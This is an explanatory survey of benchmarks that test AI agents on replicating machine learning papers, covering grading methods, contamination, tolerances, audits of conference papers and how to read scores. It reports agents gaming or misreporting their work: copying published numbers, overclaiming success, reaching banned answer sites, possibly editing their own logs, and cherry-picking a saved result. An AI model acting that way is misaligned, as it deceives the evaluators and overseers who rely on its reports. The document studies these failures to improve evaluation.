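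Salunkhe and colleagues instead audit the agent's work without repeating the experiment. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the logs and saved files and traces each number back to the command that produced it. If the records aren't enough to verify a number, the model can write its own program to recalculate a score from the saved outputs. It then gives the work a mark from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as reproduced.

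The auditor ignores the agent's own opinion of how well it did because that opinion is unreliable. Agents claimed success in 128 runs, and the auditor confirmed 73 in total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, claimed fewer successes than the auditor gave it. The auditor automatically gives a zero if it finds that an agent copied the number from the paper or typed it into the program. It gave 55 runs a zero for these and similar problems, including reports that contradicted their own evidence.

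An audit avoids running every experiment twice, which matters when one task can take 96 H100-hours. But it can't show whether the agent would get the same number again. It also relies on files that the agent could edit, including the log of its own commands, and RECLAIM has no automatic check for such changes. The auditor is told to treat the files as unverified claims.

Three people also graded RECLAIM's runs without knowing the auditor's marks. If their decisions are taken as correct, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 for deciding whether an agent had reproduced a paper. For example, if the people had also passed 73 runs, they and the auditor would have agreed on 60 of them, giving a precision and recall of 60/73, or 0.82. The auditor would have wrongly passed 13 runs and wrongly failed another 13. Only one person graded each run, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed.

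A single grading error affects a paper's result more in RECLAIM than in PaperBench, even though their F1 scores are nearly the same (0.82 and 0.83). In RECLAIM, one wrong verdict changes the outcome for the whole paper. PaperBench's judge makes dozens or hundreds of decisions about each paper, so random mistakes tend to cancel out, although a judge that is consistently too generous will still inflate the score.

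### The labour behind a rubric

Grading takes little work compared with writing the rubric. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours, spread over several weeks of drafting, review and discussion with the paper's author. The writer has to understand the paper thoroughly, and Starace and colleagues found it difficult to train other people to write rubrics well enough. This is a large part of why PaperBench has only 20 papers.

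OpenAI tried having language models write the rubrics. The models of early 2025 were good at explaining papers but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, and their drafts were so complicated that people struggled to check them. Newer models may do better.

A more reliable judge might also need less detailed rubrics. In one trial, OpenAI removed the lower levels of a rubric tree and had the judge grade larger pieces of work at once. This made grading about ten times cheaper and barely changed the score of the submission they tried it on, but the method did badly in some other cases.

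Match targets need much less human work because a language model proposes them and people only check them, which let a small university team cover 100 papers. FrontierCS 2 needs no rubric because its builders set the targets by measuring the authors' code.

The labour needed to write a rubric therefore affects which kinds of research get tested. A careful rubric can describe a messy study with several connected findings, but few groups have the time to write many of them. Benchmarks with hundreds of papers will tend to favour studies whose main claim can be expressed as one number.

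### Keeping the answer out of reach

A replication task is pointless if the agent can download the answer. PaperBench bans agents from using the authors' code or other people's replications, and it lists forbidden sites for each paper. After each run, a program searches the agent's logs for those addresses, and a person reviews any matches. Starace and colleagues found 10 violations in 646 runs and set those scores to zero. The search wouldn't catch an agent that found a copy of the code at an unlisted address.

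FrontierCS 2 cuts off the network, so the agent can reach only its language model and the program that scores its work. This is safer, but it prevents the agent from reading documentation or related papers, which human researchers do routinely. RECLAIM's agents can open web addresses but have no general search engine.

None of this helps if the model saw the code during training. When OpenAI released PaperBench in 2025, the papers were recent enough that most models probably hadn't seen their code. That is no longer a safe assumption, because developers have trained today's leading models since the papers came out in 2024. A model that remembers the authors' code won't necessarily get full marks, since the released code is often incomplete and has no script in the form PaperBench requires. But it could fill in details that the paper and addendum leave out, and its score would then overstate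 its skill at replication.

RECLAIM's papers are newer, but its agents are newer still, and Salunkhe and colleagues accept that any of the agents may have trained on the released code. The risk is lowest in the Reimplement tier, where the authors released no code. In the other tiers, a remembered setup often won't run without changes because the computers differ from the ones the authors used, which makes memory less useful. Rebuilding the benchmark from each year's conference would help more, as long as people test the new tasks before new models have trained on them.

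FrontierCS 2 has some protection because a perfect copy of the authors' code would only tie with the original. In the SVG-EAR task, for example, a copy would run at the authors' speed and miss the 0.96 target. An agent that remembered the code would still have a large head start, since it could spend its five hours improving a version that already worked. Faisal says the builders are keeping more than 100 further tasks private because of this kind of worry.

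## Checking whether the published result is right

A replication task is fair only if the published result is correct, and acceptance at a conference doesn't establish that. Reviewers seldom run code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that most volunteer reviewers don't have time to review an unfamiliar codebase in detail, and that conferences rarely check authors' answers on reproducibility checklists.

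A wrong published result can favour a dishonest agent over an honest one, because an agent that copies the number from the paper will pass unless the grader notices the copying.

Checking published results on a large scale used to take too many people. Coding agents have made it practical to check hundreds of papers, and three groups have tried this on recent ICML and NeurIPS papers.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

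From 15 July to 2 August 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the research site alphaXiv ran a public challenge to reproduce papers accepted at ICML 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to pick a paper, point a coding agent at it and publish a "logbook" of the agent's experiments, failures and results. The agent had to attempt the paper even if its authors had released no code.

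A language model then judged each claim in the logbook. Under the rules from Hugging Face (2026), a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a small-scale or "toy" reproduction earned one, and anything else earned none.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers, about a third of those that ICML accepted. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim came out as falsified or contested. Separate teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

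The 51% of papers with a verified claim and the 23% with a falsified claim may overlap, because a paper can have both. Between 26% and 49% of the papers had neither. Missing files and small-scale tests account for many of the claims that nobody could settle.

Some of the faults participants found were real. One paper's theorem about robustness was flawed. Another paper's code minimised a different loss during training from the one in its theory. In a third case, padding tokens, which are added to make texts the same length, distorted the evaluation. Some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so short experiments missed them. When the organisers contacted authors, several confirmed the findings and began corrections.

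Other claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers checked every one again.

### How to read the challenge's percentages

The points and prizes encouraged participants to cover as many papers as possible. According to public data cited in a reply to a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, the leader had published 363 logbooks and ProCreations 352, together about a tenth of the total. Each published 18 or 19 logbooks a day, so neither can have read the papers closely.

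Most participants also had little computing power. The first 750 to apply got $20 of credit each, enough for ten H100-hours at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues use for their own costs. Hugging Face told agents to use a toy experiment only when the real one was unavailable or infeasible, but many real experiments are infeasible on $20. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested whether a model solves more of ten maths problems when it gets extra tries. Its author offered this as a stand-in for the improvements that most language-model papers claim, and expected one point for each of two claims.

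Other verdicts needed no experiment. *Falsification logbook*, also by ProCreations, marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. One claim was that scores on a set of tasks drop by 45% as the problems become more complex, but the tables show a drop of 26 points, or 35%. Finding this error is useful because a benchmark builder who had made 45% the target for a replication would have set an impossible task. But the error doesn't show that repeating the experiment would produce different scores.

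In the recount, 405 claims from 240 papers had both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict, even though the same model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. Of ProCreations's 267 falsifications, 142 were of claims that GLM-5.2 had verified in someone else's logbook.

In one of these disputes, a paper's corollary covered values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations found that the claim failed at α = 2/3. Another participant found that it held at four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each was supported by the evidence in its own logbook. A verdict therefore applies only to what one logbook showed and doesn't establish whether the paper is right.

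Both the 51% and the 23% would probably have been lower with one logbook per paper, because the average paper had three and each extra logbook was another chance to verify or falsify something. Participants also chose which papers to test, and they had good reason to avoid those that looked hard to test.

### SAI's review of the oral papers

According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, a group called SAI reviewed all 168 oral papers at ICML 2026, which were the conference's most highly rated. SAI was co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. The group's system downloads a paper's code, models and data, sets up the software, runs the experiments and compares the results with those in the paper.

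In *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, 陈 (2026) also counts 168 orals, along with 536 spotlights. The spotlights are 2.2% of submissions but about 8% of accepted papers, so Mila's "top 2%" probably refers to submissions.

SAI completed 105 reproductions, though only 104 of the papers had public code, and 机器之心 doesn't explain the extra one. Thirty-four papers had more than 40% of their claims reproduced, and only eight had more than 80%. The median was between 28% and 30%, whether SAI counted every paper, only those with at least three testable claims, or only those with at least five.

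These figures may make the papers look worse than they are, because an experiment that SAI didn't run counts against the paper. Excluding the experiments that SAI never started, stopped early or couldn't fit on its hardware raises the median to between 42% and 50%. The 80% threshold is also demanding for a paper with few claims, because a paper with four claims gets only 75% if one doesn't reproduce.

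Cost explains much of what SAI left out. SAI estimates that a complete rerun of a typical oral paper would cost about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate is over $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Papers with large experiments can therefore get low scores even if everything in them is true.

Two of SAI's examples show how much the evidence varies in strength. One paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the authors had trained 6.31% in the released model, which anyone can check from the files. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model. The table may well be correct, but nobody can check it because the released code contained neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores. Four other papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn.

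### AuditOwl's search for missing code

Iversen and colleagues avoided most of the computing by examining code instead of repeating the full experiments. Their system, AuditOwl, has an agent trace a paper's results back to the code that should have produced them and look for places where the paper and code disagree. A second agent then tries to refute each finding. For about half of the findings, the agent also writes a small program that tests the alleged problem.

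AuditOwl was run on 100 papers drawn at random from the empirical papers in the NeurIPS 2025 main track. It retrieved code for 87 of them, but in only eight cases found the code behind every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high in severity. Most were missing code or differences between the paper's description and what the code does, but some were bugs or serious errors of method.

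Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings from 30 of the papers and judged two incorrect and another ten trivial. This is good evidence that the problems AuditOwl reports are usually real. It doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl misses, because the researchers assessed only what it had reported.

Because its sample is random, this audit is the easiest of the three to generalise from. With 100 papers, the Wilson interval for the share with complete code runs from about 4% to 15%. AuditOwl may also have missed some scripts that exist, which would make the true share higher. A benchmark that asks for a table whose code was never released is harder, but the number in the table may still be correct.

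None of the three audits estimates how many papers have a false main result. The challenge comes closest, but it mixes main claims with minor ones and real errors with disputes. Low success rates are not strong evidence against the papers either, since people also have trouble reproducing results. Gundersen and colleagues fully reproduced six of the 22 papers they attempted and partly reproduced five more.

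### Why an attempt misses

Suppose an agent repeats an experiment and gets 74% where the paper reports 79%. The gap alone doesn't show why the results differ. The agent may have made a mistake, needed a file missing from the paper's release, or used less data or a shorter run to save money. The results may also differ by chance, or the published 79% may be wrong.

In RECLAIM, 73 faithful runs reproduced the published result and 76 missed the permitted range, so agents missed about half the time even when they did what the paper describes. Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the causes of these misses because they didn't have people repeat the experiments on the same computers. They decided against it because of the work involved and because it would have been difficult to confirm every paper's intent with its authors.

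The uncertainty is large compared with the scores. The agents succeeded in 73 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts (18%). If all 76 misses were due to bad luck or wrong targets, their score should have been 37%.

The Retrain tier had 37 of the misses, Run had 24 and Reimplement had 15. Training results vary with the random seed, so chance could plausibly explain many of the misses in Retrain. Chance is a weaker explanation in Run, where the agent often just tests the paper's trained model. A wrong setting, different software or a mistake in the paper seems more likely there. In nearly half of the Reimplement attempts, the agent ran the wrong experiment or rewrote the method without checking it against the paper, so there was no faithful result to compare. The low number of misses in that tier therefore probably doesn't mean that papers without code are more accurate.

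Since four agents attempted each paper, their results could also help explain why a replication didn't match the published result. If three of them got 74%, the published 79% would look doubtful. If the three got 70%, 76% and 79%, chance or careless work would be a better explanation. Agreement wouldn't prove the published figure wrong, because language models with similar training may fill a gap in a paper with the same wrong guess.

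Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't seem to help. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, five agents repeated the CORE-Bench tasks five times and passed 93% of the time, but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at identifying the wrong answers.

Mistakes can also make a false claim look true. In the challenge, a short experiment could end before a counterexample appeared, and the agent would report that the claim held. If a builder relied on that report, the false claim would enter the benchmark labeled "verified".

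### What the authors can confirm

Working with a paper's author, as PaperBench did, is a good way to clear up missing details. It is a much weaker check on whether the result is right, because an author can explain what an experiment was supposed to do without rerunning it, and will usually still believe the result they published. The method is also slow, and it excludes papers whose authors don't reply or don't want to take part.

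Authors may be more useful after someone has found a specific problem. Answering "why did the released model train 6.31% of its parameters?" takes much less time than going through a rubric with hundreds of items. The confirmations and corrections that followed the ICML challenge suggest that at least some authors are willing to answer such questions.

### Reproducing the papers by hand first

*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* explains that CORE-Bench's builders reproduced all of the benchmark's 90 papers themselves. If a person has already obtained a result on another computer, an agent should at least be able to obtain it too.

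A person can reproduce a paper correctly and still write a bad question about it. When the benchmark's maintainers later examined the 45 test tasks at the hardest level, they found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers, badly worded questions, faulty grading and tasks that nobody could solve with the materials provided.

Reproducing papers by hand is also expensive when they don't come in ready-to-run capsules. Gundersen and colleagues allowed up to 40 hours per paper. At $100 an hour, the rate in OpenAI's grading estimate, checking 100 papers would cost up to $400,000, and many attempts would fail.

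Agents can make this checking faster. The maintainers ran a small randomised experiment on 20 machine learning and social science papers, and people who worked with an agent finished in less than half the time taken by people working alone. A fifth of those working alone hit the three-hour limit, while everyone with an agent finished. *VERITAS* (Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan, 2026) presents a replication tool meant to work on papers from any field, without being tied to a particular benchmark. But a builder who uses agents to decide which papers are sound will tend to approve the ones that are easy for agents to replicate.

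### Tolerances and repeated attempts

It costs almost nothing to accept results within some distance of the published number. The difficulty is choosing the distance, because the published number and the agent's number both vary by chance. Suppose an experiment's results follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the paper reports a single run. If the agent averages n runs, the difference between its result and the paper's has a standard deviation of

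σ × √(1 + 1/n).

An agent that does everything right will then miss this often:

| Tolerance on either side | Agent runs it once | Agent averages five runs |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 48% | 36% |
| 2σ | 16% | 7% |
| 3σ | 3% | 0.6% |

With a tolerance of σ, a perfect agent fails nearly half the time on a single run. Averaging five runs helps, but even averaging a thousand wouldn't bring the failure rate below 32%, because the paper's number still comes from a single run. If the paper reports the best of several runs, a perfect agent will fail more often than the table shows.

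A builder could avoid most of these failures by setting a tolerance of 3σ, but a wider tolerance makes it easier for an agent to pass with the wrong experiment. In the forgetting paper, removing the frequency prior lowered the F1 score by 0.6 points in one setup. With a tolerance of one point around the published score, an agent that left the prior out by mistake would still pass. The builder also needs to know σ, and many papers don't report it.

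RECLAIM's runs cost $12.21 each and $4,835 in total, so attempting every task five times would cost about $24,000. That is still far cheaper than reproducing the papers by hand. The 96-hour tasks would account for much of the cost if agents used the full 96 hours, though so far they seldom do.

Repeated replication attempts are comparable only if their targets are the same. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent write its own list of targets from each paper's claims. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of their study, all 158 targets matched across 12 runs on four papers, but the targets for the same paper differed between runs, and some results were closer to the published numbers than others. The perfect record is striking next to SAI's results, but the sample was only four papers, and the agent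 had to produce evidence for its targets before it could finish.

Wider tolerances and extra runs can't fix a published number that is wrong for a reason other than chance. If a bug in the paper's evaluation added ten points, the agent will miss by about ten points every time. Extra runs do make this kind of error easier to notice, because the misses will all be on the same side and about the same size.

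### Whether to drop the papers that fail

CORE-Bench leaves out any paper its builders couldn't reproduce, and there is a good case for doing so. A task with a wrong target takes as much compute to run as any other but doesn't help compare agents, because every honest agent fails it. Wrong targets also obscure the highest score an honest agent can reach. If 20% of the targets are wrong, an agent that scores 80% has done everything right, but its developers will think it can still improve.

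Dropping every paper that can't be reproduced also removes sound papers that are hard to reproduce. Suppose a builder has 100 candidate papers, of which ten have wrong results, 60 are sound and easy, and 30 are sound and hard. The builder reproduces 90% of the easy papers and 30% of the hard ones. Dropping every failure removes the ten wrong papers, but it also removes six easy papers and 21 hard ones. The share of hard papers falls from a third of the sound papers to a seventh of the 63 that remain.

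An agent with the same success rates as the builder should score 70% on the 90 sound papers. It would score 63% on all 100, because it can't pass the ten with wrong targets. It would score about 81% on the 63 that remain after the check, assuming that its luck on each paper is independent of the builder's. In this example, dropping the failures makes the score about 11 points too high, while leaving the wrong papers in makes it 7 points too low.

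With these invented success rates, dropping the failures is the better choice when more than about 16% of the targets are wrong. We can't tell from the audits whether real benchmarks are above or below that level. The challenge's 23% figure covers papers with *any* falsified or contested claim, including arithmetic errors, whereas a benchmark mostly tests main results.

A more careful rule is to drop a paper only when someone has found a specific fault, and keep the unexplained failures. NatureBench's builders did something like this with their low-scoring tasks. This rule keeps more of the hard papers, but a person has to investigate each failure, and some wrong targets will remain because nobody can find the fault. Builders could report scores with and without the disputed papers, so readers can see how much those papers affect the scores.

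Builders could also keep a paper with a known error and give credit to an agent that finds it, as the ICML challenge did. This skill is valuable because flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. But if a claimed falsification earns as much credit as a reproduction, an agent that can't get an experiment to work has a reason to blame the paper. Somebody would need to check each claim. Abid concludes that agents still need people to spot flawed assumptions and interpret behaviour that emerges only in long runs.

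## Reading the scores and correcting for which papers were chosen

Published scores on replication benchmarks range from under 3% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks, the scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and the grading methods. The choice of papers also affects scores, and readers can correct for part of that effect.

### PaperBench

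When OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025, the best agent in its main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 came second with 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Starace and colleagues read some of the logs and found that every model except Claude often stopped early, either because it treated the task as finished or because it met a problem it couldn't solve. They then tried a scaffold that kept the agent working until time ran out and told it to proceed in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%.

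o1 scored 26.6% on the three papers where the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours. It led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they worked on papers they felt confident about, could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and had only the best of three attempts at each paper counted.

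Newer models have done somewhat better on the full benchmark. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent 24 hours and one Nvidia H20 chip per paper. GPT-5.5 averaged 29.5% in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The best result, 33.7%, came from the Chinese model GLM-5 in AiScientist, a scaffold the researchers built. AiScientist divides the work among specialised agents that keep their plans, logs and results in shared files, so each can see what the others have tried.

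In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published much higher scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version that never runs the code. Qwen3.8-Max got 93.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5% and Claude Fable 5 88.8%. The table labels these scores "PaperBench" and mentions Code-Dev only in a footnote. They are comparable with the 43.4% that o1 got on Code-Dev in 2025, not with the scores above. Agents have become much better at writing code that a judge accepts, but Code-Dev scores don't show how often the code produces the paper's results.

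Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's scores on the two versions:

full score ≈ 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05.

On a line fitted to one model from 2025, a Code-Dev score of 93% would correspond to about 47% on the full benchmark. That line can't predict how a 2026 model will do, but it shows how far apart the two scores can be. GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.5% is also compatible with OpenAI's assessment in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model falls short of the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

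OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also lists a ten-paper version, Paperbench-10. Scores on a subset can depend heavily on which ten papers it contains. In the results from Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 1.5% on a paper about fine-tuning reinforcement learning models and 57.1% on one about adapting image models. It averaged 43% on its ten best papers and 16% on its ten worst.

### CORE-Bench

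When CORE-Bench was created, the best agent solved about 20% of the tasks at the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard. At that level, the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to install the software and work out how to run everything. In December 2025 the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

Their announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42% in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, but 78% when Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding. The score rose to 95% after the maintainers checked the answers by hand, accepted answers to eight tasks with grading problems, and removed a task whose data had disappeared from the web.

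Some of the grading errors came from the tolerances. The builders had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of another run should usually fall. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error.

The whole run was also fairly cheap, at $87 according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The previous best result, 51% by Claude Opus 4.1, cost $412.

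In June 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reported that 20 of the tasks had allowed shortcuts. For example, an agent could sometimes find the answer in a saved output file without running any code. The corrected version has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The best agent solved all of them and several others scored 97.4%, so shortcuts can't be the main reason for the high scores.

The maintainers also tested whether agents do well only in the kinds of research CORE-Bench covers. They wrote a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, and tried 12 agents on it, all versions of GPT-5 in Codex. Scores ranged from 84% to 100%, which is good evidence that the skill carries over to other fields. However, the maintainers removed 17 faulty tasks while preparing the set, five of them after studying the agents' wrong answers, so it may be a little easier than a fresh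 sample.

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best agents score so close to the maximum that chance could explain the differences between them. CORE-Bench has only 39 tasks, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 91%. Researchers can still use it to compare costs. GPT-5.4 on its "high" setting scored 97.4%, and GPT-5.3-Codex matched that score for about 60% less money.

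### RECLAIM

Agents have done much worse on RECLAIM. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of the papers in the Run tier and 27% in Retrain (no weights). In Reimplement (no code), Muse Spark 1.2 did best, with 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and gave each of the four agents they tested only one attempt per paper. The strongest models would probably do better.

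A language model read the logs and sorted the 400 attempts by their main outcome:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
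| Couldn't build or install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(One of the 73 successes is under "wrong released model or file".)

Many of the failures were errors of judgement, such as running the wrong experiment or not testing a rewritten method before relying on it. The two strongest agents left rewritten methods untested less often than the two weakest did, but they measured the wrong file just as often.

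The agents also used only 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available to them, or 18%. The 48 attempts at the 12 papers with the largest budget, 96 hours, used about six hours each on average, and only one succeeded. Unless the builders' estimates of more than 32 hours were far too high, most of these agents can't have run the whole experiment, and a bigger budget wouldn't have helped them. In 2025, Starace and colleagues also found that agents tended to stop early.

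### Same papers, different scores

Conference papers and their code can produce both near-perfect and very low scores because so much depends on the rest of the test. In each row below, the model and the source of the tasks stay the same, and only one part of the test changes:

| Benchmark and model | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, o1 | Agent can't stop early and works in small steps | 13% | 24% |
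| PaperBench, GLM-5 | OpenAI's basic scaffold replaced by AiScientist | 23% | 34% |
| PaperBench, o1 | Judge grades only the code | 24% | 43% |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent replaced by Claude Code | 42% | 78% |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | Maintainers correct the grading by hand | 78% | 95% |
| Corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent replaced by Codex | 51% | 95% |

No scaffold is best for every model. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored about nine points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. Two scaffolds with the same score may also succeed on different papers. Claude Opus 4.5 got 82% on the corrected CORE-Bench in both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but their results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

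Having the original code makes replication much easier. In the CORE-Bench logs, agents that found and fixed the fault in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that gave up on it and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. Some agents may have given up because the task was harder, but the gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents tried both approaches. Agents on PaperBench and in RECLAIM's Reimplement tier have no original code to fix.

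This doesn't explain why the best agent scored only 41% in RECLAIM's Run tier, where the authors released everything. Part of the reason is that CORE-Bench contains only quick experiments that its builders had already reproduced, whereas RECLAIM's builders checked that the files existed but didn't run the experiments.

RECLAIM's agents also used weaker models and a very simple scaffold. To find out how much each of these differences matters, someone would have to run the same agent on both benchmarks.

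### Weighting papers by how common they are

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of RECLAIM's 100 papers, but that doesn't mean it would reproduce 27% of the papers at NeurIPS 2025, where the three tiers aren't equally common. Salunkhe and colleagues publish the tiers' shares of the conference so that readers can correct for this:

| Tier | Papers reproduced | Success rate | Share of verified papers |
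|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 14 of 34 | 41.2% | 33% |
| Retrain | 9 of 33 | 27.3% | 44% |
| Reimplement | 4 of 33 | 12.1% | 13% |

The correction multiplies each tier's success rate by its share, adds up the results and divides by the total of the shares:

(0.33 × 0.412 + 0.44 × 0.273 + 0.13 × 0.121) / (0.33 + 0.44 + 0.13) ≈ 0.30.

The estimate rises from 27% to 30% because papers without code, which are the hardest for the agent, have less weight. Counting the 5% of papers with unavailable data as failures adds 0.05 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, which lowers the estimate to about 29%.

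These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty. With 33 or 34 papers in each tier, the 30% has a margin of about 10 points either way. A correction matters more when the benchmark's mix of papers differs more from the conference's, or when success rates vary more between groups.

The same method can correct for the mix of subjects. GPT-5.5 averaged 10% on PaperBench's four reinforcement learning papers and 34% on the other 16. If reinforcement learning made up a tenth of the papers a reader cares about, rather than a fifth as in PaperBench, GPT-5.5's adjusted score would be about 32% instead of 29.5%.

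Reweighting assumes that the papers tested in each group are like the ones left out. This isn't quite true, because RECLAIM's builders often chose the papers that needed the least compute. They could weight by tier and compute budget together, but that would make nine groups averaging 11 papers each, which is too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

### Papers above the compute cap

RECLAIM has no papers whose main claim needs more than an estimated 96 H100-hours to reproduce, so nobody knows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash would succeed on them. But it is possible to work out how much they could matter. If they make up a share *c* of the conference and the agent reproduces a fraction *r* of them, its overall success rate is

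(1 − c) × 0.29 + c × r.

The lowest possible value comes from setting r to 0, and the highest from setting it to 1:

| Share of papers above the cap | If the agent fails on all of them | If it succeeds on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 32% |
| 10% | 26% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% |

The true value is probably near the lower end. Among the papers with the largest budget, the four agents succeeded in one of 48 attempts, and papers above the cap are unlikely to be easier.

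Unpublished research is much harder to allow for. Reweighting requires a success rate for each group of papers, and an agent can't attempt a paper that doesn't exist. If half of all machine learning research went unpublished, the same formula would give a range from 14% to 64%, which is too wide to be much use. The figure of half is itself made up, because there is no list of unpublished work to count. Testing more conference papers would make the 29% more precise but wouldn't narrow this range much.

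### Training an agent to replicate papers

All of these scores become harder to interpret if developers train models on replication tasks, as the AI research company Inherent has already done. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Replica, a set of 310 tasks, and Faraday, an agent the company trained on most of them.

The tasks come from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. To make one, a language model finds a figure that shows results and removes it from the PDF. The agent gets the rest of the paper and one hour with a seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip. It has to run the experiment, usually on a smaller scale, and draw the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then grades the figure, the code and the agent's conduct against a rubric that another model wrote without seeing the original figure.

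Faraday is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It decides what to do and gives much of the programming to GPT-5.5. During training it attempted each task eight times, and the judge's scores served as the reward, making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Falck and colleagues trained it on 242 machine learning tasks and held out 68 others for testing, from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting.

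Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the science tasks. The science result is the fairer measure because Faraday had trained on the machine learning tasks. Faraday's average lead on the science tasks was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times based on its earlier attempts closed little of the gap.

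One task shows what the training may have taught. In a 2002 paper, a small neural network learned to produce precisely timed signals. At first, neither Faraday nor GPT-5.5 could get the network to learn. The coding agent Faraday was directing started to set the weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed its network towards the desired signal from the start and then picked a saved version that happened to look right.

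But Faraday had trained on feedback from the judge that scored it, so some of its lead could come from learning what that judge scores highly. Falck and colleagues had the judge and human experts rank the same attempts, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement between the judge and the experts was only 0.19, though agreement among the experts was only 0.30. The attempts were difficult cases, chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them.

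In another comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. Falck and colleagues had picked cases where the judge gave Faraday a large lead, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer it in general.

Inherent's announcement, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), presents replication as a step towards original research, because the agent has to rediscover the work that a paper leaves out. Falck and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They invented 20 variations on existing papers, each with a different data set or claim, and the judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. They caution that they never checked the judge against human judgements on tasks of this kind.

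As more developers train on replication, a rising score will become weaker evidence of general research ability. Practice can teach an agent to plan and check its experiments, which is useful beyond replication, but it can also teach habits that mainly raise a judge's scores. Contamination will also become a wider problem, because a model may have seen the authors' code and also practised replicating the same paper with a judge's feedback. Using new papers protects against both forms of contamination.

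However, new papers make it harder to compare scores from different years. Every agent that Falck and colleagues tested did worse on more recent papers. They suggest this is because the models' training data contained less about those papers and because recent experiments need more compute. If that is right, an agent could improve from one year to the next and still get the same score on a benchmark that its builders refill with new papers every year. The builders would need to run some older agents on the new papers to see the improvement.

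### What a benchmark report should disclose

A report should name the exact version of the benchmark next to the score. Qwen explains only in a footnote that its scores are for Code-Dev, and people often copy a table without its footnotes.

Anyone reporting a score should also name the scaffold, the judge, the hardware and the time limit, and state whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts. The PaperBench scores in this section came from three judges (o3-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6), so some of the score differences may come from the grading. The share of the computing budget that the agents used is worth reporting too, because it shows whether more compute could have helped.

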